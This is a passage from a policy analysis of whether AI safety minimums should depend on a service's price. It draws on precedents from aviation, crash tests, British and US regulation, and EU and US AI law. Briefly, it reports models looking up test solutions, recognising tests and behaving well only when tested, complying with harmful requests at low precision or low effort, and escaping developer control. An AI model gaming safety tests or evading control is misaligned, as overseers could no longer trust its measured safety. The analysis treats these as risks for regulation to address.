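m < (p₀ − p₁) ÷ (u − p₁).

For the invented Economy service, cutting failures from 6 to 2 per million requests would reduce the daily total from 300 to 100 if everyone stayed. If a tenth of the requests moved to a system with 50 failures per million, the total across both systems would instead rise to 340. The total would stay at 300 if just over 8 percent of requests moved.

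The estimates that Gan cites suggest that a 5 percent price increase would drive away about 5 percent of Economy's requests. In that case, the other system would need to have more than 82 failures per million to cancel the standard's benefit. Moderate compliance costs are therefore unlikely to drive away enough ordinary users to make the standard harmful, unless the other system is far less safe.

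A good safeguard gives people who intend harm a direct reason to leave. According to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said on 2 October 2026 that malicious users can still turn to models that anyone can download and run independently. She gave no figures for how many do.

Events earlier that year show how quickly alternatives can appear. In June, according to Fast Company Middle East, the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access to its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A few weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published its weights. The US requirement was an access restriction, not a minimum safety standard, and the account doesn't show that users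 switched. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) goes further, arguing that export controls can't stop advanced AI from spreading.

A standard can still delay misuse as long as open models lag behind the best closed ones. It also prevents accidents among people who never consider switching. One remedy is to require developers to test open-weight models before release, but a national rule may not reach a foreign developer. Teo's remedy includes measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as fixing software vulnerabilities, requiring strong authentication and tightening access to important systems.

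### Firms stop at the minimum

A company that has been safer than the law requires might treat a new minimum as permission to do less. If the law permits 5 serious failures per million requests, the hypothetical provider might let Standard's rate rise from 2 to 5 while lowering Economy's from 6 to 5. Standard's failures would then rise from 10 to 25 a day, and Economy's would fall from 300 to 250. The total would still fall, from 310 to 275.

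The result depends on which service people use. If Standard had 50 million requests a day and Economy 5 million, the same change would raise the total from 130 to 275.

The two economic models offer some evidence, but it conflicts. In the game with the developer and the specialist, the firms stop exactly at the minimum whenever it affects them. In Ronnen's model, the better product improves beyond the minimum. For AI, much depends on whether anything besides the law rewards safety. Some AI models in the comparison by Bonás and colleagues took almost no harmful actions, although no law set a limit for that test, so companies evidently have other reasons to invest. These could include reputation, business customers' demands or the beliefs of their staff.

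Competition can weaken those reasons. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which companies race to build AI that matches or exceeds people across many tasks. As more companies enter, each devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety. If one company can credibly commit to slowing down, the others slow down too, and all can benefit. An enforceable minimum standard could provide that commitment, but only up to the level of safety it requires.

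Governments might stop at the minimum as well. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, an essay on AI policy, considers whether a weak law could make stronger ones seem more normal or let politicians claim that they have already dealt with the problem. It finds the evidence unclear.

A regulator could prevent some backsliding by forbidding providers to make an existing service less safe, even if it would still meet the general minimum. But a company might avoid launching an unusually safe service if it could never relax the safeguards later. Publishing test results above the pass mark would be less rigid and would let customers reward better services. Arbel favours incentives for safety at a time when new regulation is scarce. Such incentives could keep rewarding improvement after a company has met the minimum.

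### Firms optimise for the test

A company can also pass by improving only what the regulator measures. Suppose 4 of Economy's 6 failures per million come from attacks in the official test and 2 come from other causes. The provider moves its safety staff to the tested attacks and reduces those failures to 1, but failures from the neglected causes rise from 2 to 6. Failures in the official test fall by 75 percent, while the true failure rate rises from 6 to 7 per million.

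No study cited here shows that a legal minimum has made AI less safe. But some models look up official solutions or show signs of recognising a test, and training a model repeatedly against a safety test could teach it to behave well only when it is being tested. Commercial pressure adds to the problem. Qian and colleagues cite DoNotPay, which marketed its product as the world's first robot lawyer, as an example of a firm exaggerating what its AI could do when buyers found quality hard to judge.

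Besides keeping some questions secret, an inspector can compare a model's results on published questions with its results on new ones of the same type and difficulty. If the model handles 99 percent of the published questions safely but only 90 percent of the new ones, the published score overstates its safety. This comparison wouldn't reveal neglected risks that neither set covers. Inspectors would also need to choose some topics without notice, examine failures reported by users and change the test when new problems appear.

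Changing the test can leave providers unsure what the law requires. To avoid this, a regulator could keep the harm threshold and the permitted failure rate public and stable, and change only the test questions and attacks. Providers would then know what they had to prevent, but not which examples the inspector would use.

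## Do other industries let a lower price buy a lower standard?

Minimum standards for airlines, cars, industrial plants and air quality don't depend on what the customer pays, but they differ in how much they allow for the cost of compliance. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) brought most small airlines under the same rules as large ones. It gave them up to 15 years to meet some of the most expensive requirements, because it feared that they would otherwise switch to smaller planes with far more accidents. Regulators who worry that a strict rule will push people towards something more dangerous can learn from this example.

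### Small planes under airline rules

The United States had two sets of rules because it once had two kinds of operator. Airlines with large planes followed Part 121 of the aviation regulations, while air taxis, which carried a few passengers on demand, followed the less strict Part 135. The FAA's *Commuter Operations and General Certification and Operations Requirements* (1995), the text of the reform, explains how this division broke down. In the late 1960s, manufacturers began building planes that held close to 20 passengers but were light enough for the air-taxi rules. After deregulation in 1978, large airlines withdrew from smaller towns and commuter airlines took over their routes.

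Parts of the industry then limited new aircraft to 19 seats to stay under looser design rules, much as an AI developer might keep a model just below a capability threshold.

Passengers didn't always choose to fly on a commuter airline. Someone who booked with a major airline could find that a smaller partner flew one leg of the trip under the major airline's code. The buyer of an AI app is in a similar position when another company supplies the model.

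A series of crashes drew attention to the difference in rules. *Commuter and Large Air Carriers* (1995), a report for Congress, links public concern to five fatal accidents within a year. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that the commuter accident rate had fallen by three quarters between 1980 and 1993 but was still twice that of large airlines on domestic flights. The FAA expected the affected airlines to have 67 more accidents over 15 years at that rate than at the large airlines' rate.

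The reform put scheduled flights in planes with 10 to 30 seats, and in jets of any size, under the large airlines' rules, whatever the fare. Alaskan operators argued that their conditions were unique, but the FAA refused them a general exemption. The rules did allow some differences in equipment, such as a seat-belt placard instead of a lighted sign in an existing small plane.

Most of the requirements applied within 15 months, but some had later deadlines.

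| Requirement | Planes affected | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed dispatcher who plans the flight with the pilot | 10–30 seats | 15 months |
| Smoke detector and automatic extinguisher in any lavatory | 10–30 seats | 2 years |
| Indicator showing whether the heater on the airspeed sensor is working | 10–19 seats | 4 years |
| Fire-resistant seat cushions | 10–19 seats | 15 years |
| Stricter take-off performance | Older designs with 10–19 seats | 15 years |

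The FAA put the human safeguards first because human error caused most accidents. It delayed the performance rules because many operators would have replaced planes of 10 to 15 seats with planes of nine or fewer, which were outside the reform and had an accident rate 14 times as high. If the reform had halved the accident rate of the larger planes, a shift of just under 4 percent of flights to the smaller planes would have cancelled the benefit, according to the previous section's formula for users who move to systems outside a rule. This calculation counts accidents, not deaths, and smaller planes carry fewer people.

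The FAA assumed that the delay would lead operators to wait until the 13th or 14th year to replace the seat cushions in their existing planes, and that planes due to retire before the deadline would never get new ones. Passengers on those planes would therefore have less protection from fire than passengers on a large airliner.

The FAA removed some requirements. It had estimated that emergency lighting would cost $2,500 per existing plane, but companies and trade groups put floor lighting alone at $8,000 to $50,000. The FAA accepted that its figure was far too low and dropped the floor lighting requirement for planes with 10 to 19 seats, whose passengers sit close to an exit anyway. An airline could also apply for a temporary exemption if, for example, a supplier had not yet delivered a part.

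After these changes, the FAA expected the reform to cost $117.8 million over 15 years, in 1994 dollars. That would be about $1.8 million per accident prevented if the reform prevented all 67 of the extra accidents, and about $18 million if it prevented only a tenth of them. The FAA expected the average one-way ticket to rise by 62 cents on planes with 10 to 19 seats and by 30 cents on planes with 20 to 30. An Alaskan trade group had predicted fare increases of 67 to 100 percent under the original proposal. The FAA agreed that Alaskan costs would be above average but did not accept most of the industry's higher estimates. A later FAA amendment addressed problems with dispatchers and communications in Alaska and elsewhere.

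Comparing each category's accident rate before and after the reform can't show whether it worked. According to *U.S. Airline Fatalities Down Substantially in 1997 from Previous Year* (1998), about half of the Part 135 fleet, with an estimated 80 percent of the activity, moved to Part 121 in March 1997. The rates could therefore change simply because each category contained different planes. An evaluation would have to follow the same airlines before and after the move.

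The 1995 reform's largest gap in coverage was at nine seats. *Safety Standards On Small Passenger Aircraft*, an earlier report by the US Government Accountability Office, had already found weaker standards and a significantly higher accident rate for planes of that size. A passengers' association objected that the reform left out the least safe scheduled flights. The reform held the flights it covered to the same standard regardless of price, but it took cost into account.

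### Cheap cars and crash tests

Crash tests are used both to enforce the legal minimum a car must meet to be sold and to produce voluntary ratings, usually in stars, which help buyers compare cars and reward makers that do better. In January 2014, Global NCAP, a British charity that promotes vehicle safety, tested five popular small cars sold in India. Autocar India's *Indian cars fail crash safety tests* (2014) reports that the charity used the United Nations' basic test at 56 kilometres per hour and a rating test at 64. The energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, so the rating test involves about 31 percent more energy.

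The Suzuki-Maruti Alto, Tata Nano, Hyundai i10, Volkswagen Polo and Ford Figo all received zero stars for protecting adults, according to Global NCAP's *Crash Tests Show India’s Cars Are Unsafe*. The five models had made up around 20 percent of new-car sales in India the year before, according to DNA's *Nano, Alto, Figo, i10 fail UK crash test, branded ‘high-risk’*.

Global NCAP tested the cheapest version of each car. These versions had no airbags, which Indian law did not then require, as Business Standard explained. Carbuyer's *VW Polo and Ford Fiesta fail India crash tests* notes that the European Polo had five stars and the old European i10 four. European and Indian buyers could therefore get very different protection from cars with the same name. Similarly, an AI model can be sold in several configurations, some with fewer safeguards.

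Airbags alone would not have solved the problem in the i10, Alto and Nano, because their structures were also inadequate. The Datsun Go also received zero stars in a later test, and Global NCAP's *UN Crash Test Standards Would Make Cars Safer In India* indicates that airbags would not have improved its protection. With airbags fitted, the Go would have satisfied a law that required only airbags, whereas a crash test measures whether the whole car protects its occupants. Similarly, an AI provider could install a required filter and still deploy an unsafe system.

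The manufacturers replied that their cars met Indian regulations. Some also argued that they could keep starting prices low only by making safety equipment optional. Autocar's *Renault, Hyundai, Mahindra and Maruti Suzuki models get zero star NCAP ratings* gives the example of the Renault Kwid, which cost from about £3,000 in India, close to half the price of Britain's cheapest new car. The argument has some merit, because the cost of airbags, like the fixed cost per token of an AI filter, is a larger share of a lower price.

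European and American law did not accept a low price as an excuse. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes in *Global NCAP tests show how cars sold in India fall short* (2014) that Nissan couldn't have sold the Go in North America or Europe. A legal crash minimum applies at every price, and a maker whose car fails the test isn't excused by the cost of passing it, although the regulator may have considered costs when it chose the test.

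Bad publicity led Volkswagen to withdraw the version of the Polo without airbags. But models from Renault, Hyundai, Mahindra and Maruti Suzuki received zero stars in later tests, so the ratings had not removed the least safe cars from the market. Global NCAP's *Safer Cars for India* welcomed an Indian ratings programme but also called for the UN's minimum crash tests.

### A limit, and then a test of cost

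Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial risks, sets a fixed limit for the worst risks and considers cost below that limit. It first published this framework for nuclear power in 1988 and later extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes the framework's three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable.

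The nuclear industry's upper and lower limits on a member of the public's annual risk of death are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If everyone in a town of 100,000 faced the same risk, an average of 10 people would die each year at the upper limit and one every 10 years at the lower limit. An operator above the upper limit normally can't justify the risk by pointing to the benefits of its plant.

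Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The legal test comes from a 1949 judgment about a coal mine, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance* quotes. The operator compares the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may refuse a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two. In symbols, it must adopt the measure unless

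C > k × B,

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the value of the harm it prevents, and k is a number greater than 1. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets k at 1.

In the less favourable case in the section on costs, the filter for the invented Economy service prevented 20 failures a day at a cost of about $1,400 each, and each failure caused a loss of $1,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let the provider omit the filter. But with a k of 3, chosen here only for illustration, the provider would have to install it, because $1,400 is less than three times the $1,000 loss.

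HSE does not say how large k must be. Its guidance, reproduced in HSE (2025), requires the disproportion to be gross in every case but doesn't define "gross". HSE suggests looking at what operators did in comparable circumstances. It also quotes a judge's view that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows, so k should be higher near the upper limit. This flexibility lets one test cover very different industries, but it makes the result harder to predict. For a new AI service, there may be no comparable case.

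The *Edwards* test compares the cost of a safeguard with the risk, not with the price of the product. Two plants with the same risk and the same available safeguard would therefore face the same test even if one sold its output for a tenth as much. Product price is irrelevant at every level of risk under this framework, but the cost of a safeguard is disregarded only when the risk is above the upper limit.

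The framework also covers people who are not customers. For onshore plants, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* counts people outside the site and considers both those at greatest risk and the risk to society. An average can hide the people at greatest risk. For example, a woman whose photographs are widely available could face more danger from an image generator than most people, even if she never uses it.

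If a safety measure transfers risk to someone else, HSE subtracts the added risk from the measure's benefit. An AI regulator that did the same would count failures on unregulated systems. In the earlier example, a tenth of Economy's requests moved to a much less safe system. The regulator would record 40 more failures a day overall, whereas Economy would have had 200 fewer if everyone had stayed.

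### Clean air without regard to cost

US air-quality law did not allow cost to be considered in setting a standard, but did allow it in the plans for meeting that standard. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit certain pollutants to the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. When the EPA revised its limits for ozone and fine particles in 1997, trucking associations, other companies and three states sued. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that the EPA could not consider the cost of compliance when it set these limits.

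The challengers argued that a very strict limit could close whole industries, and that the resulting poverty could damage people's health more than the cleaner air improved it. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the Court's opinion, accepted that this could happen but found that Congress had known about the danger and dealt with it in other parts of the law. For example, the 1970 Act let the EPA waive a deadline for a plant if pollution controls were unavailable and the plant's continued operation was essential to public health or welfare.

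Cost could enter after the EPA had set the limit:

1. The EPA found the highest concentration that public health could tolerate, then lowered it to leave a margin of safety.
2. Each state decided which sources of pollution had to cut their emissions, and could choose the cheapest effective methods.
3. When the EPA set emission standards for certain new plants, it considered the cost of the technology. For cars, it considered cost when it decided how soon a standard should take effect.

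Ozone and fine particles can harm people at any concentration above zero, so medical evidence alone doesn't provide an obvious limit. The US Supreme Court nevertheless held that the Clean Air Act didn't have to state exactly how much harm was too much. The Act called for limits "requisite" to protect public health, which the Court read as strict enough to protect health but no stricter than necessary, and the EPA had to judge what that was. The challengers suspected that the EPA was secretly considering cost. Justice Scalia replied that proof of this would be a reason to strike down the limits, not to change the law.

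Resources' *Clean Air*, an article published after the ruling, questions how disproportionate a burden Americans are willing to bear for the belief that clean air is priceless. That objection would also apply to AI. A regulator can't eliminate the chance of a serious failure without closing the service, so even a rule that ignores cost needs a reason for choosing 5 failures per million requests rather than 1.

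An air-quality limit applies to the total pollution in a place, not to each product. The closest equivalent for AI would be a cap on serious failures across all services, with the largest reductions made where they cost least. The cap itself wouldn't depend on cost but, like an average, it wouldn't guarantee a minimum standard for every configuration.

### What carries over to AI

| Rule | Price-neutral? | Cost-blind? |
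|---|---|---|
| US airline rules after 1995 | Yes, for the flights they cover | No; the FAA delayed or dropped some expensive requirements |
| Legal crash minimum | Yes | Yes, for a maker whose car fails |
| Voluntary crash rating | Neither; it sets no binding minimum | Neither |
| HSE's tolerability framework | Yes | Only above the upper limit |
| US air-quality limits | Yes | When the EPA sets them, but not when states and companies meet them |

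These precedents support applying the same standard at every price more strongly than they support ignoring the cost of compliance when setting it. They also show that a regulator can ease the burden of a common standard by allowing longer deadlines or different equipment, without permanently lowering the standard for cheap products.

The long deadlines would not suit AI. The FAA regulated planes that could stay in service for 25 to 30 years, so its rule still covered many of them after a 15-year delay. An AI company may replace a model much sooner, so the same delay could exempt the model for its whole commercial life. A configuration can change even faster. Anthropic made three changes that affected the quality of Claude Code in about six weeks in 2026. A one-time approval, like the crash test for a new car design, would have missed all three.

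Failures are also harder to count for AI. Investigators can study the wreckage of a plane crash, but for most of the accidents it studied, the FAA still couldn't tell whether any single requirement would have prevented them, and it based its estimate of the benefits on the overall accident rate. Misuse of AI is often hidden, so a regulator may not even have a reliable overall rate. It also can't depend on a fixed test, as a car regulator can, when attackers adapt.

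It also matters who is harmed. Passengers and drivers bear much of the risk from a cheap flight or a car with no airbags, but they also get the lower price. Bad medical advice from an AI model can harm the user in the same way. But the victim of a cyberattack or an altered photograph may live in another country and never have used the service. Rules on industrial safety and air pollution are closer precedents for these harms, because they protect people who never bought the product and so got no discount.

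## Do AI laws set a minimum, and does price matter in them?

AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly require companies to assess and reduce risk, but let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Most duties apply to a model, so a company that sells one model in several configurations doesn't automatically have to test each one. The laws don't set a lower standard for cheaper services, but the European Union exempts some free models from paperwork, and several American rules cover only companies with large revenues.

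### Free services under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places most duties on the *provider*, the company that puts a model or system on the EU market under its own name. The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* cover supply "in return for payment or free of charge", as long as it is part of a commercial activity. A company's free chat app would almost certainly count, but a student's hobby project might not.

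The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq, a legal publisher. The provider must manage the system's risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and security. Under Article 9, any remaining risk must be acceptable. The Act therefore requires a level of safety for these systems but doesn't define it numerically.

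These duties apply to a finished system, so they come close to covering a configuration. A later change can require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". The Act's definition, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Suppose a company sells a hiring tool at 16 bits per parameter and later switches to 4 bits to save money. If the switch was unplanned and made the tool too inaccurate to comply, it would be a substantial modification. The company would have to test the 4-bit version to know whether it still complied. A company that expects to sell both versions could include them in the first assessment.

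The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028.

The same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, as The National Law Review reported. A ban is the closest the Act comes to a fixed minimum standard, and a paywall like the one X put on Grok wouldn't make a banned system legal.

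### Duties that apply to a model

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many tasks. The rules are stricter for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause harm across the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

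The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties don't depend on the price.

A model enters the market when it first becomes available, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app. If the invented provider launched Standard in March and added Economy in June using the same model, Economy would probably not count as a new model. The provider would still have to consider risks from how people use the model, but it wouldn't automatically have to repeat every test on Economy.

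The rules are even less suited to a company that hosts someone else's model. A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, or 10²⁵ calculations for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. Ordinary quantisation needs a tiny fraction of that, yet it changed how often some of Kaya's models complied with harmful requests. A host could therefore sell a 4-bit version of another company's model without taking on the model provider's duties.

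Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that exceeds the one-third threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties, because the modified model also counts as having systemic risk.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards and recall models. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the provider is.

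### The Code of Practice

A provider can show that it meets the systemic-risk duties by following the EU's Code of Practice. If it doesn't follow the Code, it must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate, as Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* explains.

The Code includes a rule that can stop a launch. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company must do the following:

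1. Define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its models haven't reached, and explain which risks it would accept.
2. Leave a safety margin for abilities the tests may have missed and for safeguards that users may get around.
3. Go ahead with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable.
4. If they aren't acceptable, restrict the model, add safeguards or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again.

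Each company writes its own limit, and the Code sets no number that all of them must meet, so two companies could follow the Code and accept different levels of risk. The Commission's AI Office gets an unredacted copy of each company's safety framework under the Code, so it can see and challenge a weak limit.

The Code also takes some account of configurations. Companies must run short evaluations at points they choose based on factors such as who can use the model, how much computing power it uses to answer and what it can do in its environment. These points could include a new free plan, a change in reasoning effort or access to a payment system. Companies must repeat the full assessment if they substantially change how they build the model into a product.

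This still leaves the company a lot of discretion. The gpt-oss models complied with hidden harmful requests most often at low reasoning effort, which a company would miss if it tested only increases in computing. It might reasonably choose such tests because a model that thinks longer can usually do more, so the company would expect danger to increase with reasoning effort.

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model is normally one whose risks the company has already fully assessed and accepted. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, and the company must not know of any other difference, including in safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk. The company then doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety documents.

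A small model behind a cheap service could easily pass the capability part of this comparison. If it also refused fewer harmful requests, it should fail the other part. But that depends on the company knowing about the difference, and it may not have measured refusals at every precision and effort level. A stricter rule would require the company to run a paired test of the two models' safeguards before claiming that one was as safe as the other.

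### When charging changes the duties

The Act sets fewer requirements for some open-source models. Their providers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's parameters and let people use, change and share the model without paying. The Commission's guidelines interpret payment broadly, so a model can lose the exemption even if its users pay no money.

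| Arrangement | Does the Commission treat it as monetisation? |
|---|---|
| Free for academics, paid for businesses | Yes |
| Users must buy support before they can use the model | Yes |
| Available only on the provider's website, which is free but shows advertisements | Yes |
| Users must hand over personal data that isn't needed only for security | Yes, in general |
| Free model, with optional paid support | No |
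| Free model, with an optional premium version that has more features | No |
| A sale between two very small companies | No |

A developer also loses the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The licence may include reasonable safety restrictions, and the Commission accepts identity checks before a download if they don't discriminate unfairly.

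A provider that charges for a model therefore has documentation duties that it might avoid by giving the model away. The safety duties for the most capable models are price-neutral, because a model with systemic risk can't qualify for the exemption, whatever its licence or price.

Less documentation can still affect safety. A shop that builds on a model needs to know the model's limitations and which settings the developer tested. The Commission says in its guidelines that an exempt developer must still publish information about the model's use, including its limitations and what a company needs to build it into a product. This may include a suitable configuration for the intended use. A developer could warn that it had tested refusals only at 8 bits or above, though the guidelines don't require this warning. The guidelines also aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately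 decides what the Act means.

Open-source systems have a broader exemption than open-source models. The Act doesn't apply to them unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the bans or have to meet transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to an AI.

### State laws in the United States

American states have also chosen to require procedures rather than set fixed limits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found that state bills shared four requirements. A developer must write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of its models and take steps to reduce them.

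| Measure | Main approach | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework and incident reports | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any |
| New York's RAISE Act, as enacted | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Also optional, with disclosure |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Similar | Required |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Certification by private bodies that the state approves | The basis of the scheme, but developers may choose not to take part |

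Unlike the three laws, SB 813 is a bill that would give a developer with a certificate a better defence if someone sued over an injury. The private bodies that issue certificates could set demanding standards, even for individual configurations. But a developer could still sell a model without a certificate, so the scheme is closer to a voluntary crash rating than to the minimum crash standard that cars must meet by law.

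SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers, so a host that quantises a model or a shop that connects it to a payment system has no duties under them. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its most extensive duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York adopted similar thresholds in the final version of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

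A revenue threshold depends on a company's total revenue rather than the price of each service, so a company that earns billions from business customers must meet the same duties for a model it gives away. But for a company with only one service, a low price delays the point at which the law applies in full. If each request is as long as the 1,261-token exchange in the earlier example, a company charging Standard's price would reach $500 million a year at about 109 million requests a day, while one charging Economy's price would need about 1.09 billion.

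At the failure rates in the example, the company with the expensive service would cause about 220 serious failures a day when it reached the revenue threshold, while the company with the cheap service would cause about 6,500. Revenue is a poor measure of how many people a service could harm, and a threshold based on the number of users would be better. Lawmakers still have good reasons to use revenue, since it is easy to check and a revenue threshold protects small firms from fixed costs.

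### Does any state forbid a risky deployment?

SB 53 doesn't name a level of risk at which a developer must stop. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned deployment if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. CSIS lists no such ban in Illinois either. California's earlier SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and the newer bills left out that requirement.

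These laws set numerical thresholds for the size of disaster a developer has to plan for, but they don't limit how likely such a disaster may be. According to CSIS, the thresholds in the American bills are more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

The laws also don't cover smaller harms that add up over many incidents. At $1,000 per failure, Economy would lose people $300,000 a day and take about nine years to do $1 billion in damage. Even that total wouldn't count as a catastrophe under SB 53, which counts the damage from a single incident.

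SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and a developer that doesn't can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a framework limited every configuration to 5 serious failures per million requests, Economy's rate of 6 would violate it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that the companies promised. Internal controls monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a separate internal team makes sure the controls work. An outside auditor reviews both, and an independent committee of the company's board deals with any problems.

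Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and it doesn't appear to apply to the rest of the industry.

The companies and the government agreed on deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the signatories are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls". These standards set a minimum for a company's control process, not for the safety of what it sells. A company could have excellent records of how often Economy failed and still be free to sell it.

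Existing consumer law may have more force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. If a provider advertised the same protection on Economy as on Standard while knowing that Economy failed three times as often, the FTC could argue that it had deceived customers. The violation would be the false claim, so the provider could comply by changing the advertisement without making Economy safer.

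### Proposals in Congress

In September 2026, US senators discussed a stronger rule, known as a *duty of care*. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that they were considering a law to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products, with a role for federal courts. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could have asked for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would have overridden state AI laws.

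A duty to take reasonable steps doesn't depend on the price of the service, but it may depend on the cost of the safeguard. American courts sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the harm it was likely to prevent. When each failure causes a loss of $1,000, a company would probably breach the duty by leaving out Economy's filter if the filter cost $141 per avoided failure, but not if it cost $1,400. Britain's test of gross disproportion could require the filter at either cost. Congress could choose a stricter test than the one American courts use.

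Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported doubts that senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, when Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described a debate on whether such a law should override state rules.

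Other proposals include a power to stop a model, but they reserve it for extreme cases or very large companies.

Anthropic sent lawmakers its own draft AI safety bill in October 2026. Under the bill, only the Department of Commerce could block a model's release or use, and only with a federal judge's approval. There would have to be an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

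The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework covers developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Because of the budget test, a company could be covered even if it gives its models away. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

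The **AI Kill Switch Act**, a bill still in committee in late November, would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems slowed or shut down after certain incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a system is covered only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing, and a company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Price could therefore affect whether the bill applied. A free model that earned nothing would not be covered, and neither would most systems in their first year on sale, however dangerous they were.

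As introduced, the **FRONTIER Act** would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed keeping state laws that are more protective and overriding weaker ones. She called this a "federal floor", meaning a minimum for state laws rather than a failure rate for AI services.

None of these proposals would create a national body that sets a pass mark for each configuration. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models before release, but under voluntary agreements with the developers. In June 2026 the White House established a framework, also voluntary, for giving the government early access to models.

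The prospects for federal AI legislation may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Senator John Hickenlooper wants strong requirements for outside evaluation, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But a bill would have to get past a president who prefers self-policing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

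### What would the rules mean for Economy?

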